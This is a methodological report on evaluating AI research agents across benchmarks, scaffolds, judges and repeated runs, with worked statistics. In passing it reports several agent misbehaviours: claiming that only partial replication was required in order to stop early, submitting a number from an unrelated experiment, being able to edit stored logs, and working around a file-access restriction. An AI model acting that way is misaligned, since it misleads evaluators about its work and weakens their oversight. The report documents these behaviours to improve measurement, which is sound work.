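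*Web access* is hard to hold constant because the web changes. New reimplementations of the 20 PaperBench papers will keep appearing, so a 2025 list of forbidden sites blocks a smaller share of them each year. Updating the list changes the written rule but keeps the task closer to the original, and the protocol should date each version of the list. RECLAIM is stricter, because its agents have no general search engine and can open only addresses they already know or can work out.

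Access to related code can greatly increase an agent's score. In *What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, expanding the knowledge base from 42 papers to 56 raised a BasicAgent score on one PaperBench paper from 13.9% to 44.6%. The researchers chose the extra papers with that task and one other in mind, so this is a favourable case, but an agent that found similar material by browsing would presumably benefit too.

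The protocol should also cover accounts with outside services, for the same reason. Starace and colleagues gave each agent access to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, because some experiments might need them. The same credit buys access to better models every year, and a weak agent could use it to get help from a stronger model. The protocol should therefore name the outside models an agent may call.

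The most practical approach is to set limits generous enough that agents rarely reach them, and to log what agents use. The exact limit then has little effect on the score. In RECLAIM, the average failed attempt used 29% of its GPU allowance. The evaluator still has to check usage for every new model, since better agents may use time and computing power that older ones didn't.

### One attempt or the best of several

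If an agent has a probability p of reproducing a paper on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 30% chance of success on every paper would average 30% with one attempt and about 66% (1 − 0.7³) with the best of three. An agent that always succeeds on 30% of the papers and never on the rest would score 30% in both cases, because extra attempts don't help it. Real agents fall somewhere in between, so a reader can't work out an agent's single-attempt score from its best-of-three score alone.

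With partial credit, the gap is smaller but still large. On PaperBench, o1 in BasicAgent averaged 13.2% across three attempts at each paper. Scoring the same runs by the best attempt on each paper gives 18.8%, which is over 40% higher.

Best-of-three scores also depend on someone being able to tell which attempt was best. A grader with a rubric can do this, but a researcher who asks an agent for a result that nobody has published usually cannot. The main series should therefore use the average over several attempts, which estimates how well a single attempt does and is less sensitive to luck. The best score can be reported alongside it to show what the agent sometimes achieves.

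Evaluators also need a rule for scoring runs that crash. RECLAIM gives a zero to any paper without a graded run, which happened in 25 of 400 cases. Starace and colleagues left out a Gemini 2.0 Flash run that failed because of their own infrastructure and averaged the other two. Either rule is defensible, but without one the evaluator has to decide after the runs which crashes were the agent's fault, possibly knowing how each decision affects the score.

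### How well the judge agrees with people

An LLM judge has several parts, and changing any of them changes the grader, even if the main model stays the same. For each rubric item, the PaperBench judge receives the paper, the item, nearby items and the relevant files from the agent's work. If the files are too long, the judge ranks them by relevance and reads at most ten. A second model, GPT-4o, then converts the judge's written answer into a 1 or a 0.

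To test the judge, Starace and colleagues collected attempts at five papers, some written from scratch and others made by modifying the original authors' code. People graded every rubric item by hand, and the researchers compared the judge's grades with theirs. They summarised the agreement with *F1*, a measure that combines two others. *Precision* is the share of items passed by the judge that people also passed. *Recall* is the share of items passed by people that the judge also passed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

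F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score equals 1 for perfect agreement and falls if the judge is too lenient or too strict. But it does not show which, and anyone tracking a series of results needs to know.

Suppose human graders would pass 40 of 100 equally weighted items in an attempt. A lenient judge passes 35 of those 40 and 9 others, for a precision of 35/44, a recall of 35/40 and an F1 of 0.83. A strict judge passes 31 of the 40 and 4 others, and its F1 is also 0.83. The attempt scores 44% with the lenient judge and 35% with the strict one. Switching from the lenient judge to the strict one would lower the score by nine points, although both agree with the human graders equally well by F1. An evaluator should therefore report precision and recall separately, along with the average scores that the judge and the human graders gave the same work.

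PaperBench's standard judge, o3-mini at high reasoning effort, had an F1 of 0.83 on rubric items, compared with 0.49 for random grading. Using o1 instead raised F1 to 0.84 but also raised the cost from $66 to about $830 per paper. For o3-mini, F1 was 0.94 on items about results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. The low score on code is another reason to avoid Code-Dev for the main series, since Code-Dev contains only code items.

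RECLAIM reports an almost identical F1 of 0.82, but its auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, judges whether a whole run reproduced the paper's result. Three people graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's score. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. If the human graders had also confirmed 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that they and the auditor agreed on about 60, and that each accepted about 13 that the other did not.

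A wrong grade on one PaperBench item therefore usually moves the score very little, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, whereas a wrong verdict in RECLAIM adds or removes a whole paper. The chance level also differs. If people accepted about 18% of the RECLAIM runs, as the auditor did, a coin toss would reach an F1 of only about 0.27. RECLAIM's graders checked the actual runs behind its results, while PaperBench's graders checked attempts prepared for the test. Only one person checked each RECLAIM run, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed, or how much of the disagreement with the auditor came from the auditor's mistakes.

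### What happens when the judge changes

The choice of judge can largely determine a result when the criteria are loose. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-Researcher, a system that takes a project from an idea to a finished manuscript. The share of its papers rated comparable to the human originals ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on which model judged them. Both percentages are multiples of 1/22, so the sample was probably small, but a range this wide is hard to explain by sample size.

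This is probably close to the largest effect that changing the judge can have, because deciding which of two manuscripts is better depends much more on taste than checking whether a number falls within a tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues also cite an evaluation of Agent Laboratory, another system that writes papers, in which language models gave the papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave them 3.8. Judges should differ less on a benchmark with detailed criteria, but its evaluators should still measure the differences.

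The success criteria must also stay the same across reruns. When a target is a single number and the paper gives no tolerance, RECLAIM accepts results within 5% of the published value. For SharpZO's 79.42%, that means anything from about 75.4% to 83.4%. A 2% tolerance would narrow the range to about 77.8% to 81.0%, and a run that measured 76% would change from a success to a failure.

Salunkhe and colleagues use the same judging model, rubric, prompt and code for turning the judge's report into a verdict for all their published grades. They also attach the judge's name to every verdict. When they regrade a set of runs, the new verdicts overwrite the old ones, so a set never mixes grades from two judges. Keeping both the old and new verdicts would be better for a series that lasts several years, because the differences between them show how much the change of judge affected the scores.

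Freezing a judge works only while its developer still offers it, which is an argument for using an open-weight model that the evaluator can store. Even a stored judge can become less suitable, because newer agents may write much larger programs, and a judge that reads at most ten files will then see a smaller part of each one. Human graders should therefore grade a small sample of runs from each new model to check that the judge still agrees with them as often as before. The PaperBench judge can also give the same work different grades, so it is worth having it grade some runs twice.

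When the judge has to change, the evaluator should regrade all the old runs with the new one. Suppose last year's model scored 44% with the lenient judge imagined earlier, and this year's model scores 45% with the strict one. Regrading last year's runs with the strict judge gives 35%, so the gain is 10 points rather than 1. On PaperBench, regrading three attempts at each of the 20 papers would cost about $4,000 at o3-mini's prices, compared with about $24,000 to run o1 again.

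A cheaper way of grading also counts as a new judge. Starace and colleagues tried merging the lower branches of the rubric so that the judge made fewer decisions. This cut the cost of grading tenfold and barely changed the score of one attempt, but they found the results unsatisfactory in other cases.

Regrading is possible only if the evaluator has kept everything the judge needs. RECLAIM stores the agent's commands, the transcript, the software environment, the changes to released code and the final report. But the agent can edit the stored logs during a run, and the scaffold deletes very large files afterwards. An evaluator planning a long series of reruns should save a copy of the logs where the agent can't reach it, and keep any large files a future judge might need.

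### A record sheet for each run

The sheet below lists every setting discussed above, with the last column filled in for o1's score of 24.4% on PaperBench. Every entry down to the validation of the judge should be settled before the first run.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Name, variant, version and number of papers | PaperBench, full version, 20 papers |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort | o1-2024-12-17, high |
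| Scaffold | Name and version | IterativeAgent |
| Machine | Processor, GPU and operating system | One A10 GPU, Ubuntu 24.04 |
| Time | Limit and what counts towards it | 12 hours, excluding retried calls to the model |
| Web and accounts | Forbidden sites, with the date of the list; accounts and credit | Web access except for each paper's forbidden sites; Hugging Face account; $1,000 of OpenAI credit |
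| Attempts | Number per paper and how they combine | Three, averaged |
| Failed runs | Which ones score zero and which ones the evaluator repeats | Zero for using a forbidden site |
| Final check | Whether and how the evaluator reruns the agent's code | Fresh machine, one A10 GPU, up to 12 hours |
| Judge | All models, settings, prompts and the rubric version | o3-mini-2025-01-31, high; GPT-4o-2024-08-06 extracts the grades |
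| Validation | Agreement with people, and on what | F1 of 0.83 on single rubric items |
| Spending | Tokens, GPU hours and cost | About $400 per paper, plus $66 for grading |
| Score | Average, standard error and breakdown | 24.4% ± 0.7; code 43.3%, execution 4.5%, results 0% |
| Stored files | Everything needed to grade the run again | Code, script, log and output files |
| Changes | Differences from the previous entry in the series | Compared with BasicAgent: no early stopping, new prompts |

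## Choosing the scaffold

The record sheet identifies the scaffold only by name and version, but each scaffold includes many design decisions, such as what the model reads first, which tools it can call, what happens when its input grows too long, and when the run ends. Some of these decisions can change a score as much as a new model does. PaperBench allows any scaffold, so the evaluator has to choose one and know what it does.

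### What a scaffold does during an attempt

A run starts with the *prompt*, the instructions the model reads first. When Starace and colleagues tested early versions of BasicAgent, the simpler of their two scaffolds for PaperBench, some models described a plan for replicating the paper but never called a tool to carry it out. Some did not read the whole paper, and o1 tended to put the entire job into one huge message. The researchers adjusted the prompt in response. Such changes help the models that need them but can hinder a model that would have worked well without them. The researchers also made these changes using a few of the benchmark's own papers, so the scores are slightly less informative about papers the scaffold's designers have never seen.

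The *tools* determine what the model can do. BasicAgent has a command line, a way to run Python, a web browser, and a reader that shows long files a page at a time. o3-mini often had trouble using them, which must have lowered its score regardless of its knowledge of machine learning. Tools can also lead an agent to a wrong answer. CORE-Agent can send a figure to a model that reads images. On one CORE-Bench task, the image model named the wrong group in a plot, and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the error only by calculating the answer a second way. RECLAIM's scaffold has a tool for reserving GPUs, and the agent must decide how many to reserve and for how long, so RECLAIM scores partly reflect skill at scheduling.

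The scaffold may also set up the files, and mistakes in that setup affect some models more than others. In the CORE-Agent runs of one CORE-Bench task, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 found no data, searched the web for the paper's results, and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 replaced the broken links and solved the task.

Long attempts also fill the *context window*, the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once. BasicAgent makes room by deleting old messages other than the instructions, so it may lose track of what it has already tried. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a scaffold in which agents record their plans, experimental results and explanations of failures in shared files, and later agents look up what they need. With GLM-5, an open-weight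 model, AiScientist scored 33.7% on the full PaperBench, and removing the shared files lowered the score by 6.4 points. The files seem to matter most late in a run. On a set of data science competitions, removing them hardly affected whether the agent submitted a valid entry, but the share of entries that won a medal fell by 32 points.

*Retries* can happen at several levels. Repeating a failed call to the model's server stops a temporary fault from ending the run. Restarting a whole task gives the agent another attempt, which moves the score towards a best-of-several result. An agent can also retry too much on its own. In OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, 8 of the 20 failures that Nadgir and colleagues examined came from agents that tried one fix after another until time ran out.

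Some scaffolds let the main agent hand part of the work to *subagents*, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions and context. AiScientist has specialist agents for reading the paper, setting priorities, writing code and running experiments. Even without the shared files, it beat BasicAgent by 4.7 points with GLM-5. Subagents made no clear difference in Codex CLI. On CORE-Bench v1.1, the corrected version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% without subagents, 97.4% with up to three at once, 92.3% with up to six and 97.4% with up to nine. The highest and lowest scores differ by only two tasks. Rerunning one paper's code may be too small a job to benefit from splitting.

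The *stopping rule* ends the run when the model signals that it has finished, or when the run reaches a limit on time or steps. A model that tends to stop too early does better if the scaffold keeps it working, and a slow model does worse under a tight limit. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 diagnosed and fixed a crash in one paper's code and computed the correct result, but reached the 45-minute limit before it could submit the answer.

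### BasicAgent and IterativeAgent

PaperBench is an early example of how much scaffold choices matter. Models that stopped early in BasicAgent usually claimed that the task required only a partial replication. IterativeAgent prevents early stopping and asks for one step at a time. It also has a different main prompt and a standard reply for when the model produces text without calling a tool.

Chen and colleagues later ran both scaffolds with two newer models. They allowed 24 hours and used GPT-5.4 as the judge, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, but the difference between scaffolds is informative for each model.

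| Model | Tested by | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Starace and colleagues | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | Starace and colleagues | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Starace and colleagues | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Chen and colleagues | 19.3% | 20.6% | +1.3 |
| GLM-5 | Chen and colleagues | 22.6% | 22.4% | −0.2 |

The standard errors for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are below one point in both scaffolds, so the change in their ranking is probably not due to chance.

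The stopping rule and the prompts changed together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that did not often stop early in BasicAgent, so removing that option could do little to help it. Its lower score therefore probably comes from the prompts. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suit OpenAI's reasoning models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1's 24.4% in a version of BasicAgent that only prevented early stopping. They did not run that version, which would have tested this.

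With the newer models, IterativeAgent made almost no difference on average, though it cost over four times as much per paper as BasicAgent with Gemini 3 Flash and eleven times as much with GLM-5. One explanation is that IterativeAgent was designed to force o1 to keep working, which newer models do anyway. The effect varied widely between papers. With Gemini 3 Flash, switching to IterativeAgent lowered the score on a paper about pruning language models from 24.5% to 3.1% and raised it on a paper about statistical inference from 20.9% to 45.1%. Single runs on PaperBench vary a lot, so some of this is presumably luck.

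### The same models in several scaffolds

Nadgir and colleagues tested three models on the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1. They ran each model in three scaffolds: its developer's own (Codex CLI for GPT-5.4, Claude Code for the two Claude models), OpenCode and CORE-Agent. The table gives the scores, with the reasoning setting in brackets. Each task is worth 2.6 points.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
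|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (medium), 97.4% (high) | 84.6% (high) | 51.3% (medium) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (thinking) | 82.1% (thinking) | 82.1% (none) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (adaptive) | 82.1% (none) | 100% (none) |

The same models compare very differently in OpenCode and CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 solved 19 more tasks than GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent but one fewer in OpenCode. An evaluator could reasonably have used either as the common scaffold for a series, but that choice would have determined whether the series showed a difference worth reporting.

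Reasoning settings complicate some of the comparisons. GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort in both Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, so reasoning effort does not explain the 44-point gap between its scores. Opus 4.6 could think before acting in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent, where it scored higher. This is weak evidence that thinking hurt it, because CORE-Agent also had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes.

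Opus 4.6's results in Claude Code and CORE-Agent differ by only three tasks, and extra time could account for the whole difference. Five of the two Claude models' seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts. The 95% confidence intervals for the two Opus 4.6 scores also overlap (79.7% to 97.3% in Claude Code and 91.0% to 100% in CORE-Agent). These results are therefore weak evidence that CORE-Agent suits Opus 4.6 better than Anthropic's own scaffold does.

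The result for GPT-5.4 is much stronger. It did far worse in CORE-Agent, even though that scaffold gave it more time, and the intervals are far apart. CORE-Agent had one retry instead of three and a limit of 200 steps, but GPT-5.4's failed runs there averaged 36 messages, so the step limit probably didn't cause the failures. All 19 tasks it failed in CORE-Agent were within its ability, since it solved each of them in at least one other scaffold.

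A model can also get the same total score in two scaffolds but different results on individual tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, yet Nadgir and colleagues report that the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Someone who compared only the totals might conclude that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered for this model.

### What went wrong in the logs

To find out why the scores differed, Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to classify what the agents did in 390 logs, and two recurring behaviors stood out.

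The scaffold can affect where an agent gets its answer. Many CORE-Bench questions refer to a figure, but the code often prints the same value as text or saves it in a file. Reading the text is safer than estimating the value from an image. Opus 4.6 took its answer from an image in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 31% in CORE-Agent. For Opus 4.5, the shares were 3% and 62%. GPT-5.4 used an image in 1% of runs in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent.

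When the agent read a figure after running the paper's code cleanly, it got the answer right 93% of the time. Success fell to 47% when the agent had abandoned the original code, and to 60% when it had given up on reproducing the result. In those cases the agent was reading the figure as a last resort, and the figure may not have shown the right result. Opus 4.6 read figures in almost a third of its CORE-Agent runs and still solved every task.

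Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these last resorts, but their own classification of failures makes this less certain. They label only 5 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures as falling back on images or the web, and 14 as computing or reporting the wrong quantity. Each failure has only one label, though the categories may overlap, because an agent that gives up on the code can easily end up reading the wrong quantity from a figure.

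Agents also differed in how they dealt with broken code. Some found the cause of an error and changed a line or two, while others discarded the original program and wrote their own. Repairs led to a correct answer in 95.2% of 269 runs, and rewrites in 67.8% of 59. Agents presumably rewrite code more often when a task is hard, but differences between tasks are not the main explanation for the gap. On the 26 tasks where some agents repaired the code and others rewrote it, the rates were close to the overall ones, at 96% for repairs and 68% for rewrites. The gap could still arise because agents turn to rewriting when their repairs have already failed.

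Agents repaired the code in 82% of runs in Codex CLI and 49% of runs in CORE-Agent. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two scaffolds' scores, but it can't explain all of GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent. Even if GPT-5.4 had rewritten the code on every task there, it would have scored about 68% at the average success rate for rewrites, well above its actual 51.3%.

Small problems can make a run fail. In one task, the agent had to run an R script and report which study group had the highest median value on a measure of heart shape. In CORE-Agent, the run ended after eight messages. The agent didn't search deeply enough to find the script, which was one folder further down, and it took a group name from an unrelated document. The researchers also found that the scaffold's output format had caused the run to end early. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 needed 56 messages to work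 around a restriction on file access, but it ran the script and got the right answer.

Some mistakes recur even when the scaffold changes. On a drug sensitivity task, Opus 4.6 computed 0.4929241 in three different scaffolds but each time submitted 0.493, the rounded value from the figure's legend. An evaluator who sees the same mistake in several scaffolds has good reason to attribute it to the model.

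### Three policies for a series

An evaluator can use a common scaffold for all models, each developer's own scaffold, or the best scaffold anyone has found for each model. These options suit different questions, and much of the disagreement about which is fairest comes from people having different questions in mind.

Running every model in a common scaffold shows how well each does with the same tools and instructions. Salunkhe and colleagues did this for RECLAIM, using a simple loop with no model-specific guidance. They argue that developers optimise their models for different scaffolds, so an elaborate one would favour the models its designers had in mind. A simple loop also takes little work to maintain, and anyone can store the code and rerun it years later.

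The main objection is that no scaffold is neutral. If developers optimise their models for different scaffolds, a thin loop will resemble some of those scaffolds more than others. A thin loop also leaves in place weaknesses that a little help might fix. The most common mistake in RECLAIM, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method from the paper without checking any part of it against the published numbers. A reminder in the prompt might have prevented some of these failures. A rule against stopping early might have helped too, since the average failed run left most of its GPU time unused. Scores from a thin loop are therefore best read as what a model does without much help, which may be far below what it could do.

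Using *each developer's scaffold* shows what a customer can get from the product. Developers have an incentive to make their models work well in their own scaffolds, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 both scored highest on CORE-Bench v1.1 in their developers' scaffolds. The first near-perfect score on CORE-Bench Hard was also achieved with Claude Code. Using these scaffolds makes it harder to object that an unsuitable scaffold held a model back, although METR found no significant advantage for such products on its own tasks, which suggests that this objection is sometimes wrong.

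But developers keep changing their products. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0. In the later version, it ran two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. An evaluator who accepted an automatic update between two runs could have reported a drop in the model's ability when the model had not changed. Recording the version helps, and Codex CLI is open source, so an evaluator can store an old copy. Claude Code is proprietary, which makes it harder to find out what changed. Even if evaluators record every version, each new result in the series usually combines a new model with a new scaffold.

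*The best scaffold found for each model* shows how much a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. This is the relevant question for a safety threshold, because a company or an attacker could make the same effort. The AiScientist scaffold raised the PaperBench scores of both models that Chen and colleagues tested by about ten points over the better of the two older scaffolds. With GLM-5, it scored 33.7% at about $12 per paper. GPT-5.5, presumably the stronger model, scored 29.5% in Codex at its highest reasoning setting and cost about $33.

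The weakness of this policy is that the "best" scaffold depends on how hard people have looked for one. A popular model may have had dozens of scaffolds built around it, and an unpopular one none. Trying several scaffolds and reporting the highest score also inflates the result, even when no scaffold is better than the others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 39 tasks in any of four scaffolds. Its expected score in each scaffold is 90%, but the highest of the four scores will average about 95% because of luck.

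The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another. CORE-Bench has a development set of 45 papers for this purpose. PaperBench has only two development papers, too few to choose between scaffolds reliably. Nadgir and colleagues also calculated the score from picking the best scaffold separately for each task, and got 100% for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but no user could achieve that score, because it requires knowing in advance which runs will succeed.

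### When the model takes over the scaffold's work

All three policies assume that the evaluator can separate the model from the scaffold, but training makes this harder. If a developer trains a model on tasks inside a particular scaffold, the model can learn the names of that scaffold's tools, the format of its commands and how it reports errors. In another scaffold, some of that learning is useless or even harmful, because the model may keep writing commands in a format that no longer works. The same weights then make a worse agent. A comparison of models in a common scaffold therefore partly measures how closely that scaffold resembles the ones the models were trained in.

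This might partly explain GPT-5.4's trouble in CORE-Agent, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 84.6% in OpenCode, which OpenAI did not make either, though with more reasoning effort.

Context management raises a similar problem. AiScientist gets part of its advantage from having agents keep notes in files. A developer could instead train a model to keep such notes without being told to, or to summarise its own work before the context window fills up. Suppose an old model scores 23% in a simple scaffold and 29% in one that organises notes for it, while a new model keeps its own notes and scores 29% in both. Results from the simple scaffold would show a gain of six points, while results from the other would show none. Both would be correct, because the new model has learned to do what the second scaffold already did for the old one.

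A scaffold can also undo this kind of learning. If the model writes a summary into the conversation and the scaffold deletes old messages, the summary may be deleted too. A scaffold frozen before models had this skill could therefore make a better model look no better than older ones, or even worse.

Whether a skill comes from the model or the scaffold may not matter for judging how much research AI can do, since a company can use a better model and a better scaffold together. It matters more for predicting future progress. A better scaffold can improve existing models within days and at little cost. A skill that comes from training arrives with a new model, but is then available in every scaffold that doesn't interfere with it.

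For most new series, the best choice is to use a thin common scaffold for the main results and also run each new model once in its developer's scaffold. On RECLAIM, the extra run would cost roughly $1,200 per model at the prices of the benchmark's first evaluation. If the two scores are close, the scaffold is probably not distorting the series much. If the gap is as large as GPT-5.4's, the evaluator should read the logs before publishing either score. Searching for the best scaffold is worth the expense mainly when a decision depends on the most a model could do, and the result should then appear separately from the main series.

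## Separating a better model from a better scaffold

An evaluator who runs a series for several years will probably change the scaffold at some point, even after starting with a thin common one. If a new model arrives at the same time, the evaluator has to work out how much of the change in score came from the model and how much from the scaffold. This takes four scores, one for each combination of old or new model with old or new scaffold.

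In late 2025, CORE-Bench Hard provided two sets of four results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a public leaderboard that compares agents on nine benchmarks. HAL mainly used the CORE-Agent scaffold for CORE-Bench Hard until the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent its team a scaffold built on Claude Code, which scored far higher with Opus 4.5, then the newest Claude model. Sayash Kapoor announced the results on 3 December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

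### Two ways to divide 29 points

The table shows the results for two generations of Claude Sonnet on the benchmark's 45 tasks, as first graded.

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% (15 tasks) | 46.7% (21 tasks) | 13.3 points (6 tasks) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% (20 tasks) | 62.2% (28 tasks) | 17.8 points (8 tasks) |
| Gain from the model | 11.1 points (5 tasks) | 15.6 points (7 tasks) | |

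Sonnet 4.5 scored 11 points higher than Sonnet 4 in one scaffold and almost 16 points higher in the other. The gain from Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent to Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code was 29 points. Crediting all of that gain to the model would overstate its contribution by a factor of about two.

There are two ways to get from the first result to the last. Changing the model first adds 5 tasks, and changing the scaffold then adds 8. Changing the scaffold first adds 6, and the model then adds 7. Both routes add up to 13 tasks, or 29 points, but they give the model different shares. The gap between them is the *interaction*, the extra benefit that the new model gets from the new scaffold compared with the old model:

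interaction = (new model, new scaffold) − (new model, old scaffold) − (old model, new scaffold) + (old model, old scaffold)

For the Sonnet models this is 28 − 20 − 21 + 15 = 2 tasks, or 4.4 points. The total gain of 13 tasks is therefore 5 from the model alone, 6 from the scaffold alone, and 2 that appear only when both change. The data don't determine how to divide those 2 between the model and the scaffold. Splitting them equally gives the model 6 tasks and the scaffold 7, which is a reasonable summary here because the model's gain is similar in both scaffolds.

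### When the direction of progress depends on the scaffold

The same method gives a much stranger result for Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November. The newer model scored lower in CORE-Agent (42.2%, down from 51.1%) but much higher in Claude Code (77.8%, up from 42.2%). The exact score for Opus 4.1 in Claude Code is in HAL's list of runs, while Kapoor's announcement gives it only as almost 10 points below the model's CORE-Agent score.

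*CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's full leaderboard, also has results from HAL Generalist, a scaffold that the HAL team built for several benchmarks. With that scaffold, Opus 4.1 scored 35.6% and Opus 4.5 scored 33.3%. An evaluator who had kept either of HAL's own scaffolds fixed would have reported that progress had stalled or reversed, while results with Claude Code that same month showed a gain of 36 points.

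The interaction is 35 − 19 − 19 + 23 = 20 tasks, or 44 points, which is more than the total gain of 27 points from changing both. Splitting the interaction equally between the model and the scaffold would credit the model with 13 points, which doesn't match its effect in either scaffold. The report should therefore give the model's effect separately for each scaffold.

The fall in CORE-Agent also depends on the reasoning setting. HAL lists two CORE-Agent runs for each of these four models, one with high reasoning effort and one without, and the announcement quotes the better score. For Opus 4.1, that was the run without high effort. With high effort it scored 42.2%, the same as Opus 4.5 at either setting. Comparing the two models at high effort therefore shows no change, while comparing them without it still shows a fall of 9 points. The Sonnet scores quoted above are both from high-effort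 runs. Without high effort they were 28.9% and 37.8%, so Sonnet's gain would be 9 points instead of 11.

The announcement offers two hypotheses about the Opus results. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's low-level instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Later results count against a simple version of the second hypothesis. On the corrected benchmark that Nadgir and colleagues used, the stronger Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent. The gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code for Opus 4.5 also shrank from 36 points to 8. The tasks and grading had changed, and perhaps the scaffold's settings too, so it is hard to say what narrowed the gap.

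These later results also show why an interaction between model and scaffold should be interpreted carefully when scores are near the maximum. Opus 4.6 solved seven more tasks than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but only one more in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 had failed only four tasks in Claude Code, so Opus 4.6 could have gained at most four there.

The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold could serve every model. After the December results, it was considering changes that included finding scaffolds to suit particular models and asking outside developers for good ones. This makes sense for a leaderboard meant to show the best that agents can do, but it makes the four-way comparison more important for a series, because each new model may come with a new scaffold.

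### How much of this could be chance

Kapoor and colleagues explain that high costs forced them to rely on single runs for most of their evaluations, and each of the December results also comes from one run. A *confidence interval* shows how uncertain such a score is. For a proportion based on a few dozen tasks, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

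where p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down at the extremes. For an agent that solves every task, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail.

With 45 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is about 29% to 57% for a score of 42%, and about 37% to 65% for a score of 51%. The overlap is large, so the fall from 51% with Opus 4.1 to 42% with Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent may well be noise. Opus 4.5's score of 78% in Claude Code has an interval of about 64% to 87%, well above the interval for Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold.

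Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, because they ignore the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, and these say little about which model is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a *paired comparison*, which takes the difference between the two models on each task and finds the standard error of the average difference:

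standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of tasks)

In the earlier example, a team's old model reproduced 12 of 40 papers and its new model reproduced 20. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a gain of 20 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −1 to 41, so the team could not rule out that nothing had improved. If the new model reproduced 10 papers that the old one had missed, and missed 2 that the old one had reproduced, a paired comparison gives an interval from about 4 to 36 points, which excludes zero. The team needs no extra runs to get this precision, provided it has kept each model's result for each paper.

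The December totals allow a partial check even without the individual results. If two models were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to go to either, like a coin toss. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 solved four fewer tasks than Opus 4.1. The evidence of a real difference would be strongest if only Opus 4.1 solved those four tasks and Opus 4.5 solved none that Opus 4.1 missed. Four coin tosses all land on the same side 12.5% of the time, so the fall cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks than Opus 4.1. Even if the two models overlapped as little as the totals allow, with 26 tasks that only Opus 4.5 solved and 10 that only Opus 4.1 solved, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

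The Sonnet gains are less certain. The gain of five tasks in CORE-Agent cannot be significant at the 5% level either. The gain of seven in Claude Code is significant only if Sonnet 4 solved at most one task that Sonnet 4.5 missed. An interaction is even harder to measure because it combines the noise from four scores. If the scores were independent, the Sonnet interaction of 4 points would have a margin of error of about 29 points either way. The Opus interaction of 44 points would have a similar margin but would still be clearly above zero. Pairing the results by task would probably narrow both margins.

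Comparing more models also makes it more likely that some pairs will look different by chance. Six models, for example, make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. An evaluator can keep the correction small by deciding in advance to compare each new model only with its predecessor.

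### What repeated runs add

*evalci* (2026), which describes a library for analysing evaluations, warns that one model run twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeating the runs reduces this noise, but only up to a point. In Miller's analysis, the variance of an average score is

(V + R/K) / n

where n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, V is how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and R is how much results on a single task vary from run to run. In his example, tasks are spread evenly from impossible to certain. A second run then cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from having only n tasks.

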